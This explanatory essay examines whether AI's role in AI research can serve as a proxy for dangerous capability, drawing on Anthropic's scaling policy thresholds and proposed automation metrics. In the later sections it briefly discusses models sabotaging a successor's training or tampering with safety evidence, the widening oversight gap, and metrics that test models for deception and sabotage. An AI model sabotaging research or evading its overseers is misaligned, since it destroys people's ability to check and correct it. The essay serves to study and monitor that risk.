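# Measuring AI's role in AI research as a proxy for dangerous capability

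## What does it mean to measure dangerous capability by a proxy?

AI research is the scientific and engineering work of building and improving AI models. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now give a growing share of it to their models. Safety evaluators have therefore begun to measure how well a model performs an AI researcher's tasks, how much of a company's research it carries out, and whether AI progress has sped up as a result.

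The answers serve as proxies, which are quantities that people measure because they think they track something harder to measure. Climatologists, for example, use the width of tree rings to estimate the temperatures of past centuries. Here the harder thing to measure is a model's general ability to do research, including in fields such as biological weapons or cyber attack, where fast progress would be dangerous.

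### The work, and why automating it could be dangerous

There is no standard list of what AI researchers do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides the work between the two main jobs at an AI company. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, choose among them, design experiments, allocate computing power and interpret unexpected results. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. A project usually needs both. It starts with choosing a question and designing an experiment, continues with coding, training (the stage at which a model learns from data) and analysis, and ends with a decision about whether the new model is fit to release. The report counts only work that makes AI more capable, whereas *Measuring AI R&D Automation*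 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also counts research on safety and security.

A model that could do all this is worrying partly because it would make other hazards arrive sooner. When a model finds a software improvement, its developer can build it into the next model, which can then look for more. The developer can also run as many copies as its chips allow. Recursive self-improvement is this feedback, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Some writers use the term for any such feedback, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

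If the feedback is strong, abilities useful for biological or cyber attacks could appear years earlier than otherwise, and defences might not keep up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) compares viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

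People would also understand less about how the models were developed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap because models produce more code and experiments than people can review. Researchers who no longer do the work by hand may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors or a model's attempts to sabotage the work. But models leave extensive logs that reviewers can audit, and researchers who spend less time on routine coding could spend more time checking.

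People disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Toner and colleagues found this disagreement among their participants, who still broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration is possible and that preparation should start now. Several companies, in their safety policies, already treat ability in AI research as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

### Capability, role and effect

The statement that "AI is doing AI research" can refer to three different quantities that are easy to confuse. Imagine a laboratory with a hundred researchers and one new model.

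Capability is what the model can do when someone gives it the task, the tools and the time. In a trial, the laboratory gives the model a training program and eight hours to work alone. The model finds a change that cuts the cost of training by a tenth.

A model's role is the work it actually does inside the organisation and how much humans direct that work. In this laboratory, the model writes 90% of the code for experiments, and the researchers decide which experiments to run.

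Effect is the difference that the model's work makes. The laboratory now achieves in nine months an improvement that used to take twelve, so its progress has accelerated by a factor of 12/9, or about 1.33. (This supposes that nothing else has changed, which is rarely true.)

If the laboratory's security team barred the model from all research systems, its role in research would fall to zero but its capability would not change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for this difference between role and capability. It defines AI research as automatable once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. It adds that companies might still employ humans in research because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

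A model can also have a large role and very little effect. Say that writing code took up 30% of the time of a typical project and that the model makes this part ten times faster. The project still needs 70% + 3% = 73% of the old time, so the laboratory works only about 1.37 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

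overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

and with *p* = 0.3 even instantaneous coding could not push the result above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Anthropic reports a bottleneck of this kind in its own organisation: as its models produced more code, human review of that code became the thing that held work up. The effect can even be negative. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases.

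Conversely, a model with modest capabilities can have a sizeable effect on AI research. Toner and colleagues note that AI companies use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems. A model could be very useful for these tasks and still be unable to design an experiment.

Some of the argument over whether recursive self-improvement has begun seems to come from competing definitions. A research note from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attributes much of the confusion around the term to them. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of it and of related terms going back to 1965, including two from Jack Clark of Anthropic. Clark's "maximalist" version is about capability, and requires a system smart enough to design its own successor, while his "prosaic" version is about effect, and requires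 a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. A laboratory could see that speed-up without such a system, or have one and leave it idle.

### From an indicator to a danger

Someone who takes a figure about AI research as a warning of danger is making an argument in several steps:

indicator → ability in AI research → research ability in general → danger

Each arrow needs assumptions, and they are of quite different kinds.

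The assumption needed to infer ability in AI research from an indicator depends on what the indicator measures. Using a test score assumes that the test resembles the job. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give reasons to doubt this: real research has ambiguous objectives, runs over longer periods and requires coordination across projects, and a test built from public material may overlap with the model's training data. They argue that such scores can show that automation is getting closer, but might not show how far away it is.

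Measuring capability by AI's role in research assumes that a company gives work to a model because the model can do it. One measure of that role is Anthropic's estimate, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues, that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision. But cost, habit, management pressure and the skill of the staff also affect which work goes to the model. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers at AI companies know their own models well and can define tasks that suit the models' strengths. A large role may therefore partly reflect good delegation.

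If the indicator measures effect, we assume that AI caused the speed-up, but AI companies have also been expanding in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Relying on any of these indicators also means assuming that the part of research it covers is representative of the whole. Most available measures concern code and well-specified experiments, but Anthropic itself says that large gaps persist where its models must use judgement in choosing goals.

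Inferring a model's ability at research in general from its ability at AI research assumes that skills carry over from one field to another. Anthropic expects that they would. Workshop participants disagreed. Some found it self-evident that a model highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other things, while others thought each new field would need its own costly effort to gather data and adapt the model. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement largely to two questions: how much data a model needs to learn a new task, and how far it can get by thinking in fields where even the best experts have to run one experiment before they can design the next.

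AI research is a favourable case on both counts, since a model can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. Chan, Winter and colleagues observe that advances in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" capability, useful for improving algorithms, separately from a "broad" one that matters for the rest of the economy. In their model, the narrow capability can accelerate by itself. They acknowledge that this separation is a strong simplification, because rapid progress on easily checked tasks would probably extend to much of mathematics and most kinds of coding.

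General research ability leads to harm only if somebody misuses it or the model acts against human interests, and if neither safeguards nor the slowness of the physical world prevents the harm. Chan, Winter and colleagues are very worried about this outcome, but they grant that even AI systems better than humans at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulations may apply. It is also unclear how high a measurement would have to be to count as dangerous. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this as a difficulty for any metric of research automation, and notes that Anthropic, which publishes several such metrics, has not proposed values at which they would trigger limits.

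A model that was good only at AI research might still create danger by helping to build a successor that was good at biology. The worry that hazards will arrive sooner rests mostly on this possibility. It doesn't require one model's skills to carry over between fields, but it does require better algorithms to improve abilities across fields, and in the narrow case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, they might not.

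A reader who is 80% confident in each of the three links, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 51% confident in the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That may well be enough to justify precautions against a serious danger, but it would be a mistake to treat the indicator as a measurement of the danger.

### How a proxy can mislead

Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what people say it measures. It can change over time even when the method stays the same. In the imagined laboratory, the share of code that the model writes is a reasonable guide to its ability as long as researchers can choose whether to use the model. Once management orders everyone to use it, the share rises without any increase in the model's ability.

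A proxy can be a leading indicator, which changes before the thing of interest, or a lagging indicator, which changes after it. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as leading indicators, because a model can do a task before anyone uses it for that task, and they class information about a company's own use of AI as lagging. Employment figures may lag even further, since a company could sideline its human researchers before its hiring and firing changed. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what it is used to track. A model's share of the work, for example, will tend to lag behind its capability but lead its effect.

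An indicator can produce a false alarm, where it is high but the model lacks the dangerous ability, or a miss, where it is low but the model has the ability. Suppose that four out of twenty models have dangerous research ability, and that an indicator flags six models, three of them correctly. It has produced three false alarms and one miss. A lower cut-off might catch the fourth dangerous model but produce more false alarms. A false alarm leads to delay and unnecessary safeguards, while a miss leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

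Output counts are prone to false alarms. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that multiple "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Missed warnings are a greater risk where the work is hard to test. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks from engineering, through experiments and ideas, up to strategy, and warn that data on the higher-level tasks may stay scarce until shortly before full automation. Companies also tend to use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may see the evidence late.

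To count either kind of error, evaluators need an independent way to find out which models have the ability. Even then, they may disagree about what they have found. At the workshop, people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. For example, the models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress could attribute it to a short-lived fault in the software tools.

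## Why do safety policies watch AI research?

The largest AI companies publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities their models might acquire and the precautions for each. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy all have thresholds for AI research. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold four times since introducing it in October 2024, and has given several reasons for looking at AI research.

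### What would cross Anthropic's threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the threshold "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI systems that could take over all the work of large, leading research teams, or "dramatically accelerate" it, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

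That definition spans several fields, but Anthropic tests for it only in AI research. It will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions in that field holds.

The replacement condition is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

The acceleration condition is that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. The new rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, rather than extra staff, extra computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to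 even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which takes much more than twice the usual improvement because yearly gains multiply. Anthropic's example uses effective scale-up, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate needs an 81-fold scale-up.

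Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Suppose AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency improves 3 × 3 = 9-fold in a year, while computing power still grows threefold. The combined scale-up is then 27, compared with the usual 9. Because growth compounds, the rates are compared using logarithms, and log 27 / log 9 = 1.5, so overall progress is only 50% faster. Doubling overall progress would take a scale-up of 81. With the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal rate.

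The replacement condition is about what models can do, and the acceleration condition is about how much they speed up research. Neither is about the role models actually play, so Anthropic could give its models most of its research work without crossing the threshold, although that might be evidence that one of the conditions holds.

A model that crossed the threshold would count as "highly capable". Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models. It would have to get an outside review of any report on a highly capable model if the public version left out important information. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would delay development as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. It recommends that every company that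 reaches this point treat evidence of safety with suspicion, because AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments.

### From a junior researcher to a doubling of progress

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted this to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, and added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. It split the new threshold into two levels in March 2025.

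Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined both levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do everything that an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" does at the company. AI R&D-5 was the ability to speed up effective scaling so dramatically that one year brought as much progress as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average at about 35-fold a year, by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after a model's main training. Two years' progress in one would therefore be roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35). The policy also set a lower checkpoint, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic could rule out both levels for any model that fell short of this checkpoint.

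As models improved, it became hard to show that they had not reached the junior-researcher level, AI R&D-4. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic issued a completely rewritten policy that no longer included the level.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | Compared with |
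|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (2.2) | Replacing an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4), or two years of progress in one (AI R&D-5) | Average progress, early 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 (3.0) | A model that could compress two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| April 2026 (3.1) | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the rate of progress | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
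| July 2026 (3.4) | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the rate of progress | That expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly |

Anthropic made the April change partly because readers could take "compress two years" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The July change addressed cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools restored it to its old level. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which satisfies the April comparison, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might continue unchanged if other factors kept cancelling out AI's contribution. It wants the threshold to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

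The acceleration condition now depends partly on Anthropic's record of its own past progress, which it can observe. But a company could rely heavily on automated research to keep up its normal pace and still remain below the threshold, unless its models could also replace the whole research staff.

### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes three dangers from automated research. A country with a sudden lead in technology could gain the power to wage war or monitor its citizens in new ways. AI systems with dangerous goals could exploit technology that they had helped to invent. Automated AI research could also speed up AI progress enough to create a very broad set of other risks. The company had no agreed estimate of how likely these dangers were, but its "best working guess" was that automated research is the AI threat most likely to transform the world.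 Anthropic's proposals for legislation also list automated research as one of four catastrophic risks that developers should have to test for, alongside biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control of AI systems.

The July policy gives three reasons for assessing only AI research. The field "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths", it is "more tractable to assess" than others, and acceleration there could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly. The February Risk Report describes AI research as "the domain we understand best" and as an "early proxy" for the ability to automate research in key fields. According to the policy's record of changes, when Anthropic added the threshold in 2024, it expected that skill in AI research might be "an early warning sign" of the ability to automate research elsewhere.

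Anthropic openly uses AI research as a stand-in, but in these passages it does not argue that AI research resembles research on weapons, robotics or energy. In the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the definition of a highly capable model included a hope of developing "additional metrics for other domains over time". The April version omits that hope, and its definition refers only to the threshold for AI research.

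Anthropic's evidence has the same focus. For its February assessment, the company drew on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a technical document published with the model. The card compares the model with an entry-level research engineer or scientist. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the August Risk Report noted signs of acceleration in automated research. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the growth still fell short of the doubling that the policy requires.

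### Developers can observe their own research

The main practical reason for watching AI research seems to be that AI companies already employ experts in it and can observe what happens when those experts hand their work to a model. To assess a model's ability in biological research, a company would have to recruit biologists, learn what their work involves and arrange laboratory time.

Anthropic's February evidence included results from two internal collections of research tasks. On the first, Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks, so the results could not measure any ability beyond that level. On the second, it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to a junior researcher, but the designer of the tests had set that threshold by personal judgement.

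Because its tests no longer settled the question, Anthropic relied on other evidence. It surveyed 16 members of its technical staff, and none thought it more likely than not that better tools could enable the model to replace a junior researcher within three months. They said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Anthropic also found that the pace of improvement from one model to the next was fairly steady, though it had "low confidence" in this estimate. METR (2026) reviewed the case and agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate to show this.

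Close observation gave Anthropic information that no outside test would have provided, such as why the model fails at week-long tasks, but it did not produce a measurement that outsiders could readily check. Outside checks matter because the company that makes the judgement also bears the burden if a model crosses the threshold. The acceleration condition also partly requires a developer to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which even close observation cannot reveal.

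### AI research could multiply other abilities

Anthropic's claim that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats is about timing. Suppose AI systems are three years away from some dangerous ability in chemistry at the normal rate of progress. If that rate doubles today, they are a year and a half away. The same applies to every other hazard that depends on the general progress of AI, so a single measurement is relevant to all of them.

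This is a good reason to watch AI research even if a model's skill at it does not predict its skill elsewhere, provided that the feedback is strong and that better algorithms also improve abilities in the dangerous fields.

But the same argument doesn't justify treating a model's result in AI research as an estimate of its current ability in chemistry. To learn whether a successor built with that model's help is dangerous, evaluators would still have to test the successor in chemistry.

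The argument also leaves out hazards that can arise without faster AI research. A developer might train a model on a large body of specialised data and make it excellent at robotics research without speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons would apply even without any acceleration. The definition of automated research includes energy and robotics among its examples, but the July policy has no separate threshold for either.

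### How early the warning would come

If AI systems automate AI research before any other field, a model that cannot automate AI research cannot automate the other fields either. Anthropic used this reasoning in February, when it took the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research as sufficient reason to consider the risk from automated research low in all key fields.

A strong result in AI research would support a much weaker conclusion than a poor one. Anthropic chose the field partly because it suits the strengths of current AI systems, so success there is a poor guide to success in harder fields. If ten models can automate AI research, and only two of them and no other models can automate biology, evaluators who use AI research as a warning sign for biology will catch both dangerous models, but eight of their ten warnings will be false. Whether AI research is an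 acceptable stand-in therefore depends a good deal on whether evaluators want to rule out an ability or confirm it.

Even for ruling out dangerous abilities, the proxy works only if AI systems become good at AI research before they become dangerous in other fields, which is not certain. The report that found Claude Opus 4.6 unable to replace a junior AI researcher also gives its results in biology. The model scored 48.3% on a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, against 22.1% for human experts. It also beat the human baseline on all four tasks that Anthropic selected from LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests on topics such as laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. The comparison is uneven because answering questions is much easier than holding a research job. Still, AI systems may overtake people in some parts of the work sooner than in others, and a model could become dangerous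 in one field by being very good at the few parts that matter there.

It is also unclear how much time a warning would leave. The 2025 policy had three steps: tasks of a few hours, the work of a junior researcher, and a dramatic acceleration. The current policy's threshold for automated research keeps only the highest step. Anthropic grants that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards, but has not added any.

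The replacement condition could in principle give warning before a company used its models' ability, but the acceleration condition is likely to give less. Anthropic may act on an expected doubling in the rate of progress, but if it waits to observe one, progress will already have sped up. At double the normal rate, six months spent confirming the trend would bring a year's worth of ordinary progress.

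### Direct tests elsewhere are costly or hazardous

Having a volunteer make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps would be illegal and reckless. Anthropic has come closest to such a test with what it calls an uplift trial, in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria.

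Participants without Claude scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This was below Anthropic's threshold of a 2.8-fold improvement, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Such trials are expensive, so it reserves them for less advanced models when it is unclear whether they need stronger safeguards. Frontier models already have these safeguards, and Anthropic assesses them with automated tests.

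Tests of this kind are proxies too. Anthropic acknowledges that it tests models on tasks representative of the skills involved rather than on the dangerous tasks themselves. It also finds it hard to estimate from good scores how much a model would help an attacker over months of real work, partly because experts disagree about how much depends on practical skill that can't be learned from text.

The cost and danger of the real task therefore justify using a stand-in, but they don't show that AI research is the best one. Planning exercises and harmless laboratory work are also safe, and they resemble weapons research more closely than writing code to train a model does. In energy or robotics, danger is an even weaker reason to use a stand-in, because a test might consist of improving a battery or a robot's grip, which could be slow and expensive but would put few people at risk. Anthropic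 doesn't cite danger as a reason for judging automated research through AI research, only that AI research is more tractable to assess.

This leaves Anthropic open to the objection that it chose AI research for convenience. A field that suits current AI systems and is unusually easy to assess is unlikely to be typical of research as a whole. But waiting for a representative sample of fields would leave developers with no evidence in the meantime. That is a fair defence of a temporary measure, and the July policy does describe the focus on AI research as "for now". Rough tests in one or two other fields would make the defence more convincing, because they would give some indication of how far AI systems' ability in AI research exceeds their ability in other fields.

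### Harm without full automation

The February Risk Report based its conclusion on Claude Opus 4.6 being unable to fully automate research. METR objected that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it, and that this could also contribute to the danger. The acceleration condition, which Anthropic spelled out in April, partly addresses this objection because a doubling of progress would now count even if people still did some of the work.

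A speed-up smaller than a doubling would not count. If AI made progress 1.5 times as fast, a hazard three years away would arrive in two, and governments and safety researchers would have a year less to prepare. Anthropic seems to have chosen a doubling because it is interested in the point at which acceleration starts to cause further acceleration. It may be reasonable to expect the kind of risk to change at that point, but serious harm could occur well before it.

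AI could cause some harms without accelerating research. One of Anthropic's weapons thresholds concerns AI systems that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree produce and use known chemical or biological weapons. A model could do that by explaining existing knowledge, even if it couldn't discover anything new.

Sabotage is another example, closely connected with AI research. A model that writes much of a company's code might be able to tamper with the training of its successor, or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether that successor is safe. In 2025 Anthropic treated sabotage from within as the main threat from a model that could do a junior researcher's job. When it removed the junior-researcher level in February 2026, it introduced a separate threshold for sabotage. This threshold covers systems that a company relies on heavily and that have extensive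 access to sensitive assets, and it requires only a "moderate capacity" for acting independently and for subterfuge. A model's role in research matters directly for this threshold, because each new task and permission gives the model more opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic concluded in its February Risk Report that some of its models had already reached the threshold, although it judged them far from able to automate its research.

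## How do evaluators choose what to measure?

Anthropic's threshold depends on whether its models could replace its research staff or have doubled the rate of progress. Nobody can observe either condition directly, so evaluators must choose something they can count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes fourteen metrics. It sorts them into four groups by how a company would collect the data: running experiments, surveying staff, monitoring research as it happens, or consulting its records of people, spending and rules.

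| Family | Metric | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI research tasks | To see whether models could do the work |
| Experimental | People, models and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | To see whether people still add anything |
| Experimental | Staged sabotage by a model that has orders to misbehave | To see how often the company's safeguards would catch it |
| Experimental | Tests for deception, sabotage and cheating | To see how much oversight models need |
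| Experimental | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | To track the pace of AI progress |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | To see where AI helps, and which teams it helps most |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | To see whether important choices are passing to models |
| Operational | Researchers' use of their time | To see which activities models have taken over |
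| Operational | Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | To see whether oversight is keeping up |
| Operational | Real attempts by models to subvert research | To see how much oversight models need in practice |
| Organisational | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | To see whether AI is replacing staff or widening the gaps between them |
| Organisational | Distribution of computing power | To see how much goes to the company's own AI agents |
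| Organisational | Capital share of research spending | To see whether money is moving from people to machines |
| Organisational | Actions that models may take without approval | To see how much authority models have |

Scores on research tasks are leading indicators, but many of the other metrics lag. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that by the time the lagging metrics show a worrying trend, there may be much less time to act. The number of researchers could even rise at first, although a fall would be the expected sign of automation. AI tools make each researcher more productive, so companies might hire more of them until the last tasks that need a person are automated.

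Chan and colleagues warn that automating the final bottleneck in AI research could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. By Amdahl's law, if models do 95% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research can go at most 20 times as fast. If models do 99%, the limit is 100 times. An increase of four percentage points can therefore make research five times as fast, provided that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, holds it up.

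### Money, computing power and time

Three of the metrics show how much can lie behind a simple figure. The capital share is the percentage of a company's research spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = (computing costs for research / total research spending) × 100

Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million a year on computing power for research, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else, so its capital share is 60%. If AI agents take over half the staff's work, and the laboratory moves $150 million from salaries to the chips that run the agents, the share rises to 75%. Chan and colleagues would expect automation to cause this kind of rise.

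But if the laboratory kept all its staff and spent an extra $1 billion on a large training run, the share would rise further, to 80%. Higher chip prices or wasteful use of chips would also raise it. If AI tools made researchers so valuable that their salaries doubled, the share would drop from 60% to 46% despite the automation. The metric's main attraction is its low cost, because companies already keep the accounts and tax rules offer a standard definition of research spending.

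A breakdown of computing power helps separate some of these explanations. The company would record how much it uses for each stage of training, for experiments, for testing, for serving customers and for internal inference, which means running models for its own staff. The computing power used by many coding agents would then show up as internal inference rather than training.

A growing company will use more of everything, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing a laboratory's use of its own models with its customers' use. If the laboratory's agents go from 5 units of computing power to 10 while its customers go from 20 to 40, the ratio stays at one to four, and growth could explain the whole increase. If customers stay at 20, the ratio doubles, which suggests that the laboratory is relying more on its own models. But the ratio could also double if the laboratory's use stayed the same and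 customers' use fell by half. More efficient models would also make the ratio harder to interpret, since agents could do the same work with less computing power.

Companies probably track their computing power closely already, but competitors could learn a lot about a company's resources and research from the details. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for the main stage of training, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

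A company would measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that classifies the activity on each person's screen. The categories would include traditional research work, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, and work with AI, such as instructing a coding assistant, reviewing its output and fixing its mistakes. The company would report both the mean and the median share of time for each category, because a few heavy users of AI can distort the mean. If two researchers out of ten spend 80% of their time directing models and the other eight spend 10%, the mean is 24% but the median is 10%.

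Chan and colleagues would treat a shift in researchers' time from traditional research to work with AI as strong evidence of automation. It would show that people's jobs had changed, which test scores can't show. But a researcher who used to spend 16 hours a week coding, and now spends them reviewing a model's code, may be checking good code or fixing bad code. Hours are also a poor measure of effort or results, and software that monitors employees' screens would miss an idea that came to someone on a walk. Time can also shift because the company has changed its priorities. Employees may object to the monitoring.

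### What makes a good indicator

Chan and colleagues discuss each metric's value, feasibility, limitations and commercial sensitivity. Their discussion suggests several qualities an evaluator should look for in a metric.

Evaluators should choose an indicator close to what they want to measure. For example, a survey of what models did in recent decisions is a more direct measure of automation than a list of what they are permitted to do. The list could understate automation if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

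A measure should also have room to rise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability. Measures of efficiency avoid this ceiling but can miss a limit on the best score models can reach. For example, reaching 50% on a test might become cheaper every year while the best score any model can achieve stays at 75%.

Some measures take far more resources than others. A staff survey needs a few questions and people willing to answer them. A proper comparison of people, models and mixed teams needs skilled participants, matched tasks and agreed rules for how people and models work together. Even then, the results are hard to compare from year to year because a new group of participants may have different skills.

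Comparisons between companies have similar problems. Two companies might both report defects in 5% of the AI-produced analyses that passed human review. If one counts a quick glance as a review and the other requires a detailed audit, the figures mean different things.

Companies may also have reasons to manipulate the results. High scores attract customers and recruits, so a company might publish its good results and leave out the bad ones. A company that feared government intervention might understate how much of its research it had automated.

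Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but most of the other figures would come from inside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could survey staff using a standard method, or estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources. Even invited evaluators may see less than they need. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call METR's recent assessment of Anthropic the most extensive independent one to date, but complain that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence and that a planned check on computing power for safety work was dropped midway.

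Here is roughly how five common indicators fare. The ratings are a matter of judgement.

| Indicator | Closest to | Room to rise | Cost | Comparable between companies | Hard to manipulate | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Capability, on set tasks | Often little | Low once the test exists | Yes, with the same set-up | Partly | Yes, if they have the model and the test |
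| Share of work led by AI | Role | Up to 100% | Moderate | Only with shared definitions | No | Only with inside access |
| Code volume | Role, in one activity | Unlimited | Very low | Poorly | No | Rarely |
| Staff survey | Effect, as staff perceive it | Depends on the questions | Low | Only with the same questions | No | If they run the survey |
| Rate of progress | Effect, from all causes | Unlimited | Moderate to high | Fairly well | Partly | Partly, from released models |

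Outsiders can most easily check benchmark scores and the rate of progress, but these don't show whether people or AI did a company's research. The share of work led by AI measures this directly, but outsiders have to trust the company's records and definitions. This is a good reason to use several indicators together, as Chan and colleagues recommend. If a company reported that AI led much more of its research, but its staff noticed no benefit and its models improved at the usual rate, an evaluator would have reason to recheck how the company defined "led".

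### From counting work to counting decisions

Proposals for what to measure have changed as models have taken over more of the routine work. A workshop report by Toner and colleagues, published in January 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, ranks research tasks in a way that implies the kind of work AI does matters more than the amount. Once models write most of the code, further gains in coding are less informative than the scarcer evidence that models can choose good experiments.

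By October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had found no systematic reporting on three quantities: the share of research that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026). This was true across the industry, from AI laboratories to the leading hardware makers.

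Measuring where ideas come from would be especially valuable, because it connects what AI does with the progress that results, but it would also be hard. Suppose a researcher asks a model for twenty ideas, rejects nineteen and reworks the last one with a colleague, and the result makes training 10% cheaper. The company could credit the model, the researchers or both. Without an agreed rule for assigning credit, two companies with the same history could report opposite findings.

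Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the systems that monitor them, went further in November 2026. They argued that measures of how much work AI does are "already saturated or soon will be". The share of code written by AI, which Anthropic reports is above 90%, can't rise much more. Counts of AI activity can keep growing, but they become hard to interpret. When OpenAI worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, it ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They generated so much text that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read it. That figure shows the scale of the effort but gives little indication of how much the text advanced the research.

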